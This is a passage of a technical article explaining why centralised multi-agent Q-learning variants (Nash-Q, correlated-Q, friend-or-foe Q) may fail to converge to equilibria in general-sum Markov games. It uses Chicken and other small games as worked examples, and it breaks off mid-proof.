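# Why centralised Q-learning struggles to converge in general-sum Markov games

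## Markov games, equilibria and the shared learning rule

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its basic algorithms. For a single decision-maker in an environment with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning provably finds the best way to act. From the 1990s onward, researchers extended it to several players, each with their own rewards. Well-known extensions include Nash Q-learning, correlated Q-learning and friend-or-foe Q-learning. All three keep the form of the original update but replace its maximum operation with the solution of a small game.

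The single-agent guarantee mostly no longer holds after that replacement. In general-sum games, where the players' rewards are neither exactly opposed nor identical, the learned values may never converge, or they may converge to values from which an equilibrium cannot be derived.

### Q-learning with one agent

The single-agent setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward with mean r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise its expected discounted reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts for 10γ² now, or 8.1 if γ is 0.9.

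A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the state value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onward under a given policy. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define the Q-value Q(s, a) as the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For an optimal policy the two quantities satisfy a pair of equations that bear Richard Bellman's name:

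Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′

V(s) = max Q(s, a), with the maximum running over actions a

An agent needs only the optimal Q-values to act optimally. In each state, it takes an action with the largest Q-value. When several actions tie, any of them will do, so several policies are optimal even though the optimal Q-values are unique.

Value iteration solves the equations by repetition. It starts from arbitrary numbers, puts them into the right-hand sides for every state and action, and takes the results as the new values. Each recomputation of a Q-value from the immediate reward and the value of the next state is a backup. The method needs the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. Q-learning does without them: as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, it works from sampled transitions alone,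 and it updates only the current state and action where value iteration sweeps across all of them. After taking a in s, receiving r and landing in s′, the agent changes a single entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum running over next actions a′

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new sample. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, describe Q-learning as a stochastic form of value iteration. Next states occur with their true probabilities, so the value of the state the agent reaches is an unbiased estimate of the sum in the Bellman equation.

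Value iteration converges because the backup is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two tables by a fixed factor below 1. Regehr and Ayoub (2021) give a short proof in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. Let d be the largest difference between corresponding entries of two arbitrary tables. When both tables are backed up, the immediate rewards cancel because they are the same in each, leaving γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between the two tables' maxima in each state. These maxima differ by at most d, since the entry that attains the larger maximum has a counterpart in the other table at most d below it. The average is therefore also at most d, so after one backup the tables differ by at most γd.

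Because the backup is a contraction, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that the backup has exactly one fixed point, a table that it leaves unchanged, and that repeating it from any starting table converges to that fixed point. With γ = 0.9, forty-four sweeps leave less than one per cent of the initial error.

Sampling adds noise, and Q-learning needs further conditions to average it away. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k on the k-th visit meets this condition, but a constant rate does not. Watkins and Dayan's original proof constructs an artificial decision process that replays recorded experience and shows that this process approaches the real one, without using the contraction. Jaakkola and colleagues introduced a proof that does use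 it. On average, each update shrinks the error by the factor γ, and they used stochastic approximation theory to deal with the remaining noise. Both proofs assume a look-up table with a separate entry for every state and action. The multi-agent algorithms in their original form also use such tables, so neural networks and other approximations do not cause their failures to converge.

The contraction argument uses only one property of the maximum, which is that it never magnifies a difference between its inputs. The proof would still hold if any other operation with this property replaced the maximum, but the solution of a game may not have it.

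### Several players

A Markov game, or stochastic game, models several players acting in a shared environment that moves between states. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 for two players with opposed interests. In each state, all players choose actions simultaneously, and their choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The state and joint action determine each player i's reward Rᵢ(s, a) and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of the next state. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is an ordinary matrix game played repeatedly. If only one player has a choice in each state, it is a turn-taking game.

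Players may base their actions on the full history of play. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, and the player draws from that distribution on every visit. A stationary policy is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on a single action in each state.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player and with independent randomisation, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, state the condition formally. If Vᵢ(s, π) is player i's value from state s when everyone follows the joint policy π, then

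Vᵢ(s, π) ≥ Vᵢ(s, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ))

must hold for every player i, every starting state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ stands for the unchanged policies of the others. The alternatives include policies that depend on history, which makes the condition look hard to check. Single-agent theory removes most of the difficulty. As long as the other players keep to stationary policies, they are simply part of player i's environment, and player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Such a process always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so those are the only deviations that matter.

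### One matrix: Chicken

The game of Chicken is small enough to solve by hand but has several equilibria. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver yields, daring gives a driver 7 and yielding gives 6. If the other driver dares, yielding gives 2 and daring gives 0. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other, so there are two deterministic equilibria. Row gets 7 in the one where Row dares and Column yields, and 2 in the one where Row yields and Column dares. Mutual yielding has the highest total payoff, 12, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could switch to daring and get 7 instead of 6.

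In the remaining equilibrium, both players randomise. Let p be the probability that Column yields. Row then expects 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p from yielding and 7p from daring. Row is willing to mix only if these are equal, which requires 3p = 2, so p = 2/3. By symmetry, Row also yields with probability 2/3, and each player expects 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. There are no other equilibria. If p is above 2/3, Row strictly prefers to dare, and if p is below 2/3, Row strictly prefers to yield. In either case, Column's best reply leads back to a deterministic equilibrium. Row's equilibrium payoff is 7, 2 or 14/3, depending on the equilibrium.

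A correlated equilibrium drops the requirement that players randomise independently. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everybody knows, and privately tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. In Chicken, the mediator could toss a fair coin between "Row dares, Column yields" and "Row yields, Column dares", much as a traffic light does. A driver told to dare can infer that the other will yield, so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. A driver told to yield can infer that the other will dare, so obeying earns 2 and disobeying earns 0. Both therefore obey, and each has an expected payoff of 4.5. Independent play cannot reproduce this outcome, because two drivers who each dare half the time collide in a quarter of their meetings. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and a linear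 program can find a correlated equilibrium. In a Markov game, a stationary correlated equilibrium assigns such a distribution to each state.

Every finite discounted Markov game has a stationary equilibrium, for any number of players and any discount factor below 1. Hansen and Nie credit this theorem to Fink (1964) and Takahashi (1964). A learning algorithm that fails to reach a stationary equilibrium has therefore failed to find one that exists. But the theorem is much weaker than the single-agent result. The equilibrium may require randomisation and need not be unique. For example, if the players repeat Chicken as a one-state Markov game with γ = 0.9, playing any one of the matrix's three Nash equilibria in every round is a stationary equilibrium, and the three are worth 70, 20 and about 46.7 to Row. The theorem also doesn't supply a contraction that would converge to any of these equilibria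 when applied repeatedly.

### The learning rule

The multi-agent algorithms start from a fact about stationary equilibria. Give every player i its own Q-values over joint actions. Under a stationary joint policy π, these satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

Vᵢ(s) = Σ π(s, a) Qᵢ(s, a), with the sum running over joint actions a

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2006) presents these equations as the analogue of Bellman's. They replace the maximum with an average over joint actions, weighted by the policy, so the policy has to be specified separately.

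The stage game at a state is the one-shot game whose payoffs are the players' Q-values there. A stationary joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game exactly when, in every state, it is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game defined by its own Q-values. If a player could gain in some stage game, it could also gain in the Markov game by deviating once in that state and then returning to its policy. Conversely, suppose that no player can gain in any stage game. Then each player's values satisfy the Bellman equations of the decision process it faces when the others' policies are fixed. By the contraction argument, those equations have only one solution, so the player is already doing as well as it can.

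The algorithms use this description of an equilibrium to search for one. The equilibrium's Q-values are unknown, so the algorithms solve the stage games defined by their current estimates and use the solutions to improve those estimates. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) give the general form in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*:

1. In state s, each player usually acts according to a solution of the current stage game there, and now and then picks a random action so that every joint action keeps occurring.
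2. The learner observes the joint action a, the rewards r₁, …, rₙ of all the players, and the next state s′.
3. It builds the stage game at s′, in which joint action a′ pays player i the current estimate Qᵢ(s′, a′).
4. It applies a selection rule, which picks one equilibrium of that stage game. Player i's expected payoff in this equilibrium becomes Vᵢ(s′).
5. It backs up every player's table: Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) ].

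With a single player, the equilibrium in step 4 is the best action, and the procedure is ordinary Q-learning. If the model is known and the procedure sweeps over all states instead of sampling steps, it becomes multi-agent value iteration. Shapley's 1953 method for zero-sum games already worked this way, so Albrecht and colleagues remark that he may count as an early inventor of single-agent value iteration. Michael Littman's minimax-Q, published in 1994, is the version of this method that learns from samples.

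The algorithms differ in which solution they use in step 4. In Nash Q-learning (Hu and Wellman, *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, 2003), the learner computes a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Greenwald and Hall's *Correlated Q-Learning* (2003) uses a correlated equilibrium. In Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning, each player treats the others either as friends, who help it reach its best joint action, or as foes, who try to keep its payoff low.

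Chicken shows how much can depend on this step. Suppose the current Q-values at s′ are the payoffs in the matrix, Row has just received a reward of 1, Row's old entry for the joint action is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The three Nash equilibria then lead to three different updates.

| Equilibrium selected at s′ | Row's value there | Row's target, 1 + 0.9V | Row's new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row dares, Column yields | 7 | 7.3 | 5.65 |
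| Row yields, Column dares | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Both yield with probability 2/3 | 14/3 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

All three rows use the same experience and the same starting tables. In a single-agent problem, these would completely determine the update. Here the update also depends on the selection rule, and if that rule picks different equilibria on different visits, Row's entry has no single target to approach.

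The procedure also needs a lot of memory, because each player's table has an entry for every joint action in every state, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a toy foraging task with three agents and six actions each, which has 6³ = 216 joint actions. A learner with a table for each agent would store 648 numbers per state.

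### What "centralised" means

The procedure is centralised because whoever runs it has every player's Q-table. One program may hold all the tables and issue the actions, or each agent may run its own copy, observe everyone's actions and rewards, and simulate the other agents' tables. The two arrangements are equivalent as long as the copies start from the same numbers and use the same learning rates and selection rule. If the selection rules differ, the copies can select different equilibria. In Chicken, Row might select the equilibrium that gives Row 7 while Column selects the one that gives Column 7. Both then dare and get 0, although their tables record expected payoffs that total 14 in a game whose highest total is 12.

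The textbook by Albrecht and colleagues uses the similar phrase "central learning" for a different method, in which one program combines the players' rewards into a single number, such as their sum, and runs ordinary Q-learning over joint actions. This turns the game into a Markov decision process, so the learning converges. The policy it finds need not be an equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, the sum is largest when both drivers yield, but each would rather dare if the other is yielding. The algorithms discussed here keep the players' rewards separate because they aim for an equilibrium.

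When agents run Q-learning independently, each with a table for its own actions only, learning can be unstable because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Centralisation rules out this explanation. A central learner observes all the rewards, and the rewards and transition probabilities behind its joint-action tables stay fixed. If its values still fail to settle, the cause must lie in the update rule.

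### Three things that "converges" can mean

With one agent, saying that Q-learning converges covers three claims: the Q-table settles, its final values are optimal, and the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state is optimal. In Markov games these claims are separate, and published results often establish one without the others.

The weakest claim is that the Q-values settle, which can happen even when the players' policy is not an equilibrium. In the one-state version of Chicken, for example, a selection rule could ignore the stage game and always pick mutual yielding. The backup then evaluates a fixed policy, and Albrecht and colleagues prove that such a backup is also a contraction. With γ at 0.9, each player's value converges to 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. Row's Q-value for daring while Column yields converges to 7 + 0.9 × 60 = 61, so Row would do better to deviate.

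A stronger claim is that the Q-values converge to equilibrium values, meaning the Q-values of some stationary equilibrium of the Markov game. A user of the algorithm presumably wants an equilibrium policy, but even equilibrium values do not guarantee that the policy read from them is one, because actions can tie. In a single-agent problem, it does not matter how the agent breaks a tie. In a game, a player may have to choose between tied actions with exact probabilities to keep another player from deviating, and the equal Q-values do not determine those probabilities.

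Greenwald and colleagues ask whether multi-agent value iteration converges to a stationary equilibrium policy, which is a demanding standard. Albrecht and colleagues likewise use convergence of the joint policy to a solution as their main criterion, and list weaker ones for algorithms that cannot meet it, such as convergence of the policy's average over time or of the average return. In large games, researchers often cannot check any of these criteria, so they plot the players' returns during training instead. A flat curve is poor evidence of equilibrium, since returns can stop changing while the joint policy meets none of the criteria.

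## Friend-or-foe Q-learning: convergence without a guarantee of equilibrium

The learning rule's values converge to those of an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in common-interest games, where all players receive the same reward. Friend-or-foe Q-learning uses the backups from these two classes in every other kind of game. It always converges, but often to something other than an equilibrium.

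### Minimax-Q

A zero-sum game needs only one Q-table, since Column's entries are Row's with the sign reversed. The difficulty is to say what makes a policy good when its success depends on the opponent. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, followed game theory and judged each policy by its result against the opponent that makes it look worst. The value of a state is then the most that the agent can guarantee itself there:

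V(s) = max min Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

The maximum runs over the agent's probability distributions π, the minimum over the opponent's actions o, and the sum over the agent's actions a. This number is the minimax value of the stage game, and a linear program computes it. Take rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z. To guarantee an expected payoff of v, it must satisfy one inequality for each opponent action:

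- against rock: y − z ≥ v
- against paper: z − x ≥ v
- against scissors: x − y ≥ v

The left-hand sides sum to 0, so v cannot exceed 0, and playing each action with probability 1/3 achieves 0. An agent that always plays the same action can guarantee only −1. The optimal policy in a zero-sum game may therefore have to randomise, which ordinary Q-learning never learns to do.

Minimax-Q uses the minimax value V in the usual Q-learning update. After each step, the agent moves Q(s, a, o) towards r + γV(s′), then re-solves the linear program at s to update its policy and V(s). Turn-taking games don't need the linear program, because they have an optimal deterministic policy.

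The agent explores by sometimes acting at random, but it controls only its own half of each joint action. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman concedes that an uncooperative opponent can keep the learner in a fraction of the states, leaving it with a policy that plays very badly in the others. He prefers the guarantee of R-Max, a 2002 algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. R-Max builds a model of the game and assigns the largest possible reward to states it has rarely visited, which draws the agent towards them. In zero-sum games it behaves near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps, whereas minimax-Q's guarantee applies only in the limit.

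### Why the minimax backup is a contraction

The single-agent convergence proof needs only one property of the maximum: it never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. The minimax value also has this property.

If the corresponding entries of two payoff matrices of the same size differ by at most d, their minimax values v and w also differ by at most d. Some strategy π guarantees v in the first matrix. In the second, the expected payoff of π against any opponent action is a weighted average of entries, each at most d lower than its counterpart in the first, so π guarantees at least v − d. Since w is the most that any strategy guarantees in the second matrix, w ≥ v − d. Exchanging the matrices gives v ≥ w − d.

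In rock, paper, scissors, for instance, raising the payoff for rock against scissors from 1 to 1.3 can raise the value by at most 0.3. The value actually rises by about 0.03, because the opponent responds by playing scissors less often.

The rest of the argument is the same as for one agent, with minimax values in place of maxima, so the discounted backup is a contraction.

Shapley proved this for a known model in 1953. Littman writes in the retrospective that he could not at first prove that the sampled version converged. He and Csaba Szepesvári proved it in 1996 by working out general conditions for convergence that minimax-Q satisfies. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the assumptions about exploration and learning rates are the same as in the single-agent case, except that they apply to joint actions instead of individual actions.

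In zero-sum games, convergence holds in all three senses. The table converges to the values that every equilibrium of the game shares. Ties between strategies don't prevent the players from reaching an equilibrium, because each player can choose any strategy that guarantees its minimax value in each state. Any such strategy also limits the opponent to the opponent's minimax value, so neither player can gain by deviating.

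### Common-interest games

When all players receive the same reward, they can share one table, and the natural backup takes the largest entry in the stage game:

V(s) = max Q(s, a), with the maximum running over joint actions a

Friend-Q is ordinary Q-learning over joint actions, so the single-agent convergence proof applies unchanged. The limit gives the highest value the team can achieve. A joint policy that achieves this value is a Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that benefited one player would raise the whole team's reward above its maximum.

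However, players can still fail to coordinate when joint actions tie for the highest Q-value. Suppose two people meet in a corridor again and again, and each steps to their own left or right. If they choose the same side, they pass each other and get 1. Otherwise they get 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q-value is 10 for each of the two matching joint actions and 9 for each mismatch. Even if both players have learned these values, one may act on "both left" and the other on "both right", in which case they block each other and get 0 in every round.

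In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) solve this by giving the agents a shared ordering of joint actions for breaking ties. They also point out that exploration needs coordination. If five agents each explore independently on a tenth of their moves, all five follow the best known joint action on only 59% of steps (0.9⁵). One of their variants makes the agents explore in unison on a fixed schedule, always trying the joint action they have tried least. A central program that issues all the actions needs no extra mechanism to coordinate tie-breaking or exploration.

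Agents can also reach agreement without a shared ordering. In 2002, Wang and Sandholm presented optimal adaptive learning, the first algorithm to converge with probability 1 to an optimal Nash equilibrium in any common-interest Markov game. Each agent replaces the stage game with a simpler one that gives a reward of 1 for an optimal joint action and 0 for anything else. It then draws a random sample of recent joint actions from memory and usually plays the best reply to that sample. If the other agents all kept to their parts of an optimal joint action throughout the sample, the agent plays its own part. Because the samples are random, the agents eventually break out of a pattern in which they repeatedly fail to coordinate.

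In a 2005 report on correlated Q-learning, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich proved that certain variants of the algorithm also converge to stationary correlated equilibrium policies in zero-sum and common-interest Markov games. In zero-sum games, the choice of equilibrium does not affect the values, because every correlated equilibrium produces the same backup as minimax-Q. Each player could ignore the mediator and play its minimax strategy, so in a correlated equilibrium it must receive at least its minimax value. The two players' minimax values add up to zero, and so do their payoffs, so each player receives exactly its minimax value.

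In common-interest games, the choice of equilibrium does matter. The corridor game has a third equilibrium, in which both players choose sides at random and each expects only 0.5 per round. A rule that always selects the equilibrium with the largest total payoff avoids this one, and its backup is then the maximum over joint actions. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) lists the same two classes as those where value iteration with Nash equilibria converges to a stationary equilibrium policy.

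### Friends and foes

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, carried both backups over to games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Before learning starts, each player labels every other player a friend or a foe, and the labels stay fixed. With two players, player 1 uses one of two formulas:

Friend: V₁(s) = max Q₁(s, a₁, a₂), with the maximum running over both players' actions

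Foe: V₁(s) = max min Σ π₁(a₁) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂), with the maximum running over player 1's distributions π₁, the minimum over a₂ and the sum over a₁

Friend-Q uses the first formula and foe-Q the second. With more players, the two combine. Let f be a joint action of player i and its friends, and e a joint action of its foes. Then

Vᵢ(s) = max min Σ x(f) Qᵢ(s, f, e)

where the maximum runs over probability distributions x on the friends' joint actions, the minimum over e and the sum over f. If player 1 has one friend and one foe, and everyone has two actions, player 1 solves a zero-sum matrix game with four rows and two columns.

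The algorithm converges in every finite discounted Markov game, for any rewards and any labels. Player i's backup uses only player i's table, so the learning splits into a separate problem for each player. Each problem is a zero-sum game between player i and its friends on one side and its foes on the other, or a single-agent problem if player i has no foes, and the contraction argument covers both cases. The labels don't have to be mutual, so Row may treat Column as a friend while Column treats Row as a foe. Players need to observe one another's actions, but not one another's rewards.

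At convergence, player i's friend value is the most it could receive if everyone else served its interests, and its foe value is the most it can guarantee whatever the others do. A player that follows its foe policy will therefore receive at least its foe value on average against any opponent. A Nash equilibrium strategy offers no such protection if the other players depart from the equilibrium. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, accordingly grant the guaranteed-payoff strategy a "prescriptive force" that they deny to Nash equilibrium.

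### When the limit is an equilibrium

Friend-Q finds equilibrium values if the game has a coordination equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that gives every player the highest value any joint policy could give that player. The friend value is defined as that highest value, so it equals the player's value at the coordination equilibrium.

Foe-Q finds equilibrium values if the game has an adversarial equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which no player is hurt when other players change their policies. Suppose player 1 in a two-player game receives v at such an equilibrium. Player 1's equilibrium policy guarantees v, because player 2 cannot lower the payoff by changing its own policy. Player 1 cannot guarantee more than v, because it has no better reply to player 2's equilibrium policy. Its foe value is therefore v. In a single stage game, an adversarial equilibrium is a saddle point,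 while a coordination equilibrium is a global optimum.

Both results concern values, and ties between actions can still lead to policies that do not form an equilibrium. Friend-Q has the corridor problem whenever several joint actions are best for everyone. An example for foe-Q is a game in which Column always receives 0. If Column plays left, Row gets 0 from either action. If Column plays right, Row gets 1 from "up" and 2 from "down". "Up, left" is an adversarial equilibrium, and foe-Q correctly learns a value of 0 for both players. But every action guarantees at least 0 to the player who takes it, so the players may end up at "up, right", where Row would gain by switching to "down".

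Every common-interest game has a coordination equilibrium, and every two-player zero-sum game has an adversarial one. Shoham and colleagues found it hard to think of natural games outside those two classes that have either kind of equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example, with an adversarial equilibrium. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. At mutual defection, neither player gains by switching, and a switch by one player helps the other. Foe-Q learns that defecting guarantees at least 1, so both players defect, and the learned values and policy match the equilibrium. Friend-Q also leads to mutual defection, but only because each player wrongly assumes the other will cooperate while it defects, so each expects 5 and receives 1.

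### Chicken with friends and foes

Chicken has neither kind of equilibrium. Each driver's highest payoff is 7, but the two get it in different cells of the matrix, so no outcome is best for both. An adversarial equilibrium would have to give each driver its foe value. That value is 2, because yielding guarantees 2, daring guarantees only 0, and any mix of the two guarantees less than 2. None of the three Nash equilibria gives a payoff of 2 to both drivers.

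The outcome depends entirely on the labels:

| Row treats Column as | Column treats Row as | Values learned (Row, Column) | Resulting play | Actual payoffs | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 7, 7 | Both dare | 0, 0 | No |
| Foe | Foe | 2, 2 | Both yield | 6, 6 | No |
| Friend | Foe | 7, 2 | Row dares, Column yields | 7, 2 | Yes |
| Foe | Friend | 2, 7 | Row yields, Column dares | 2, 7 | Yes |

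When both drivers use Friend-Q, each dares because it expects the other to yield. They crash, and either would do better by yielding and getting 2. When both use Foe-Q, each yields because that guarantees it at least 2. Each gets 6, but either could get 7 by daring. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed in 2001 that a learning algorithm should always converge to a stationary policy, and that this policy should be a best response to what the others are doing. Foe-Q converges to a stationary policy here, but the policy is not a best response.

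By luck, the mixed labels produce an equilibrium with the correct values. The labels decide which driver gets 7 and which gets 2, and neither driver can tell from its table that the outcome is stable.

More experience doesn't correct the friends' mistake. Suppose they repeat Chicken as a one-state Markov game with γ = 0.9. Each driver's value converges to 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70, and its Q-value for mutual daring converges to 0 + 0.9 × 70 = 63. Further crashes leave that Q-value at 63, because each update adds the immediate reward of 0 to the discounted value of a future in which the other driver yields, even if the drivers actually keep crashing. Two foes each learn a value of 20, although mutual yielding is worth 60 to each.

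Friend-or-foe Q-learning converges because it ignores the other players' payoffs. Suppose two variants of Chicken have the same payoffs for Row but different payoffs for Column. If Column prefers to dare whatever Row does, Row yields in the only equilibrium, and if Column prefers to yield whatever Row does, Row dares. Row's Q-table is the same in both games, so with a fixed friend or foe label Row takes the same action in both, and in one of them that is not its equilibrium action. A rule that picks the equilibrium action in both games has to use Column's Q-values in Row's backup, and the convergence proof then no longer applies because it handles each player's table separately.

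## Nash Q-learning and the conditions its convergence proof needs

Nash Q-learning (Nash-Q) computes each player's backup from every player's table, whereas friend-or-foe Q-learning uses only that player's own. Hu and Wellman introduced Nash-Q in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1998), with a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium under specified conditions. The proof relied on a lemma that the backup is a contraction. In *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Bowling gave a counterexample to the lemma and strengthened the conditions so that the lemma holds. The repaired theorem is correct, but wherever its conditions hold, Nash-Q computes the same values as Friend-Q or Foe-Q.

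### The backup and its cost

Nash-Q follows the shared learning rule and selects a Nash equilibrium (σ₁, …, σₙ) of the stage game at the next state s′. Player i's value there is

Nashᵢ(s′) = Σ σ₁(a₁) ⋯ σₙ(aₙ) Qᵢ(s′, a₁, …, aₙ), with the sum running over joint actions

The probabilities multiply because the players randomise independently. The sum uses Row's table directly and depends on Column's table through the strategies, since Column's payoffs determine what Column is willing to play.

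Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Nash Q-learning has the same structure as minimax-Q. Nash Q-learning stores a list of values in each table entry, one per player, and solves the stage game with a quadratic program instead of a linear program.

To see where the quadratic terms come from, let Row have payoff matrix A and strategy x, and let Column have payoff matrix B and strategy y. Write xAy and xBy for their expected payoffs. Let u be a number that none of Row's actions can beat against y, and v a number that none of Column's actions can beat against x. The program chooses x, y, u and v to maximise

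xAy + xBy − u − v

With u and v at their smallest, the objective xAy + xBy − u − v is minus the total that the two players could gain by deviating. It is never positive and equals 0 exactly at the Nash equilibria. In Chicken, mutual yielding scores 6 + 6 − 7 − 7 = −2, because each driver could gain 1 by daring. The mixed equilibrium scores 14/3 + 14/3 − 14/3 − 14/3 = 0. The terms xAy and xBy multiply Row's probabilities by Column's, which makes the problem quadratic. In a zero-sum game these terms cancel, leaving a linear program. With three players, the objective contains products of three probabilities.

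Such a program can have local maxima below 0, so simple hill-climbing may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. An exhaustive alternative is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability, solve for the probabilities that make those actions equally good, and check that no other action does better. If two players have six actions each, there are 63 possible sets per player and 3,969 pairs of sets to try. With ten actions each, there are more than a million.

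The learner has to solve a stage game after every step of experience. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024), which adapts Nash-Q to games between large coalitions, gives this computational burden as one reason for moving to a neural-network method that doesn't solve stage games.

### Global optima and saddle points

The convergence theorem restricts the stage games that may arise, using two kinds of equilibrium that *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines formally. A global optimum gives every player its highest possible payoff, and a saddle point is an equilibrium where no player is worse off when the others deviate. These are the stage-game versions of Littman's coordination and adversarial equilibria, respectively.

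The theorem keeps the single-agent requirements on exploration and learning rates, applied to joint actions. It adds that one of two conditions must hold:

- **Condition A:** every stage game, in every state and at every step of learning, has a global optimum, and all agents use the payoffs of that equilibrium in their updates.
- **Condition B:** every stage game, in every state and at every step of learning, has a saddle point, and all agents use the payoffs of that equilibrium in their updates.

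A run that satisfies Condition A in some stage games and Condition B in the others does not qualify.

Global optima and saddle points both avoid the ambiguity in Chicken, where Row's equilibrium value can be 7, 2 or 14/3. Every global optimum of a stage game gives each player its maximum payoff, so a player's value is the same at all of them. Every saddle point gives player i its minimax value, as in the friend-or-foe analysis, so player i's value is also the same at all saddle points of a stage game. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) relies on this in its own convergence proof.

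A global optimum and a saddle point of the same game can have different values. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets 0. Hunting the stag together is a global optimum. Hunting hares together is a saddle point, because a hunter who switches to the stag alone drops from 1 to 0 and raises the other's payoff from 1 to 2. A learner could back up 3 on one visit and 1 on the next, and both values would come from permitted types of equilibrium. The conditions must therefore specify which equilibrium the agents use, as well as require that it exist.

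Chicken has neither type because the drivers get their highest payoffs in different cells, and no equilibrium gives both drivers their minimax value of 2.

Random payoffs give a rough estimate of how often a stage game has a global optimum or a saddle point. If all eight payoffs in a two-player, two-action game are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, Row's highest payoff and Column's highest payoff fall in the same cell with probability 1/4, so one game in four has a global optimum. A cell is a saddle point for Row if Row's payoff there is higher than what Row would get by deviating and lower than what Row would get if Column deviated. Three random numbers fall in a given order with probability 1/6. The same holds for Column, so a given cell is a saddle point for both players with probability 1/36, and the game has a saddle point with probability 1/9. With ten states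 and independent payoffs, the chance that every stage game has a global optimum is about one in a million. Real games are not random draws, but nothing about partly conflicting interests makes either property more likely.

### Why the backup contracts under either condition

The convergence proof must show that the equilibrium value of a stage game never changes by more than the largest change in its payoffs. The single-agent argument then applies, with the equilibrium value in place of the maximum.

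Suppose the corresponding entries of two sets of tables, Q and Q̂, differ by at most d. At some state, let σ be the equilibrium selected under Q and v its payoff to player i, and let σ̂ and v̂ be the corresponding equilibrium and payoff under Q̂.

Suppose first that σ and σ̂ are both global optima. Rawat argues that under Q̂, σ gives player i a payoff of at least v − d, because that payoff is a weighted average of entries that are each at most d lower than under Q. Since σ̂ is a global optimum under Q̂, it gives player i at least as much as σ does there, so v̂ ≥ v − d.

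If both are saddle points, the comparison goes through a mixed case, in which player i plays σᵢ and the others play their parts of σ̂. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses this chain to show that a player's equilibrium value cannot rise when its table entries fall. Allowing for a difference of d, the steps are:

1. Under Q̂, player i cannot gain by deviating from σ̂ᵢ to σᵢ, so v̂ is at least the payoff of the mixed case under Q̂.
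2. That payoff is at most d lower than the payoff of the mixed case under Q.
3. Under Q, player i is keeping to its part of a saddle point while the others depart from theirs, so it still gets at least v.

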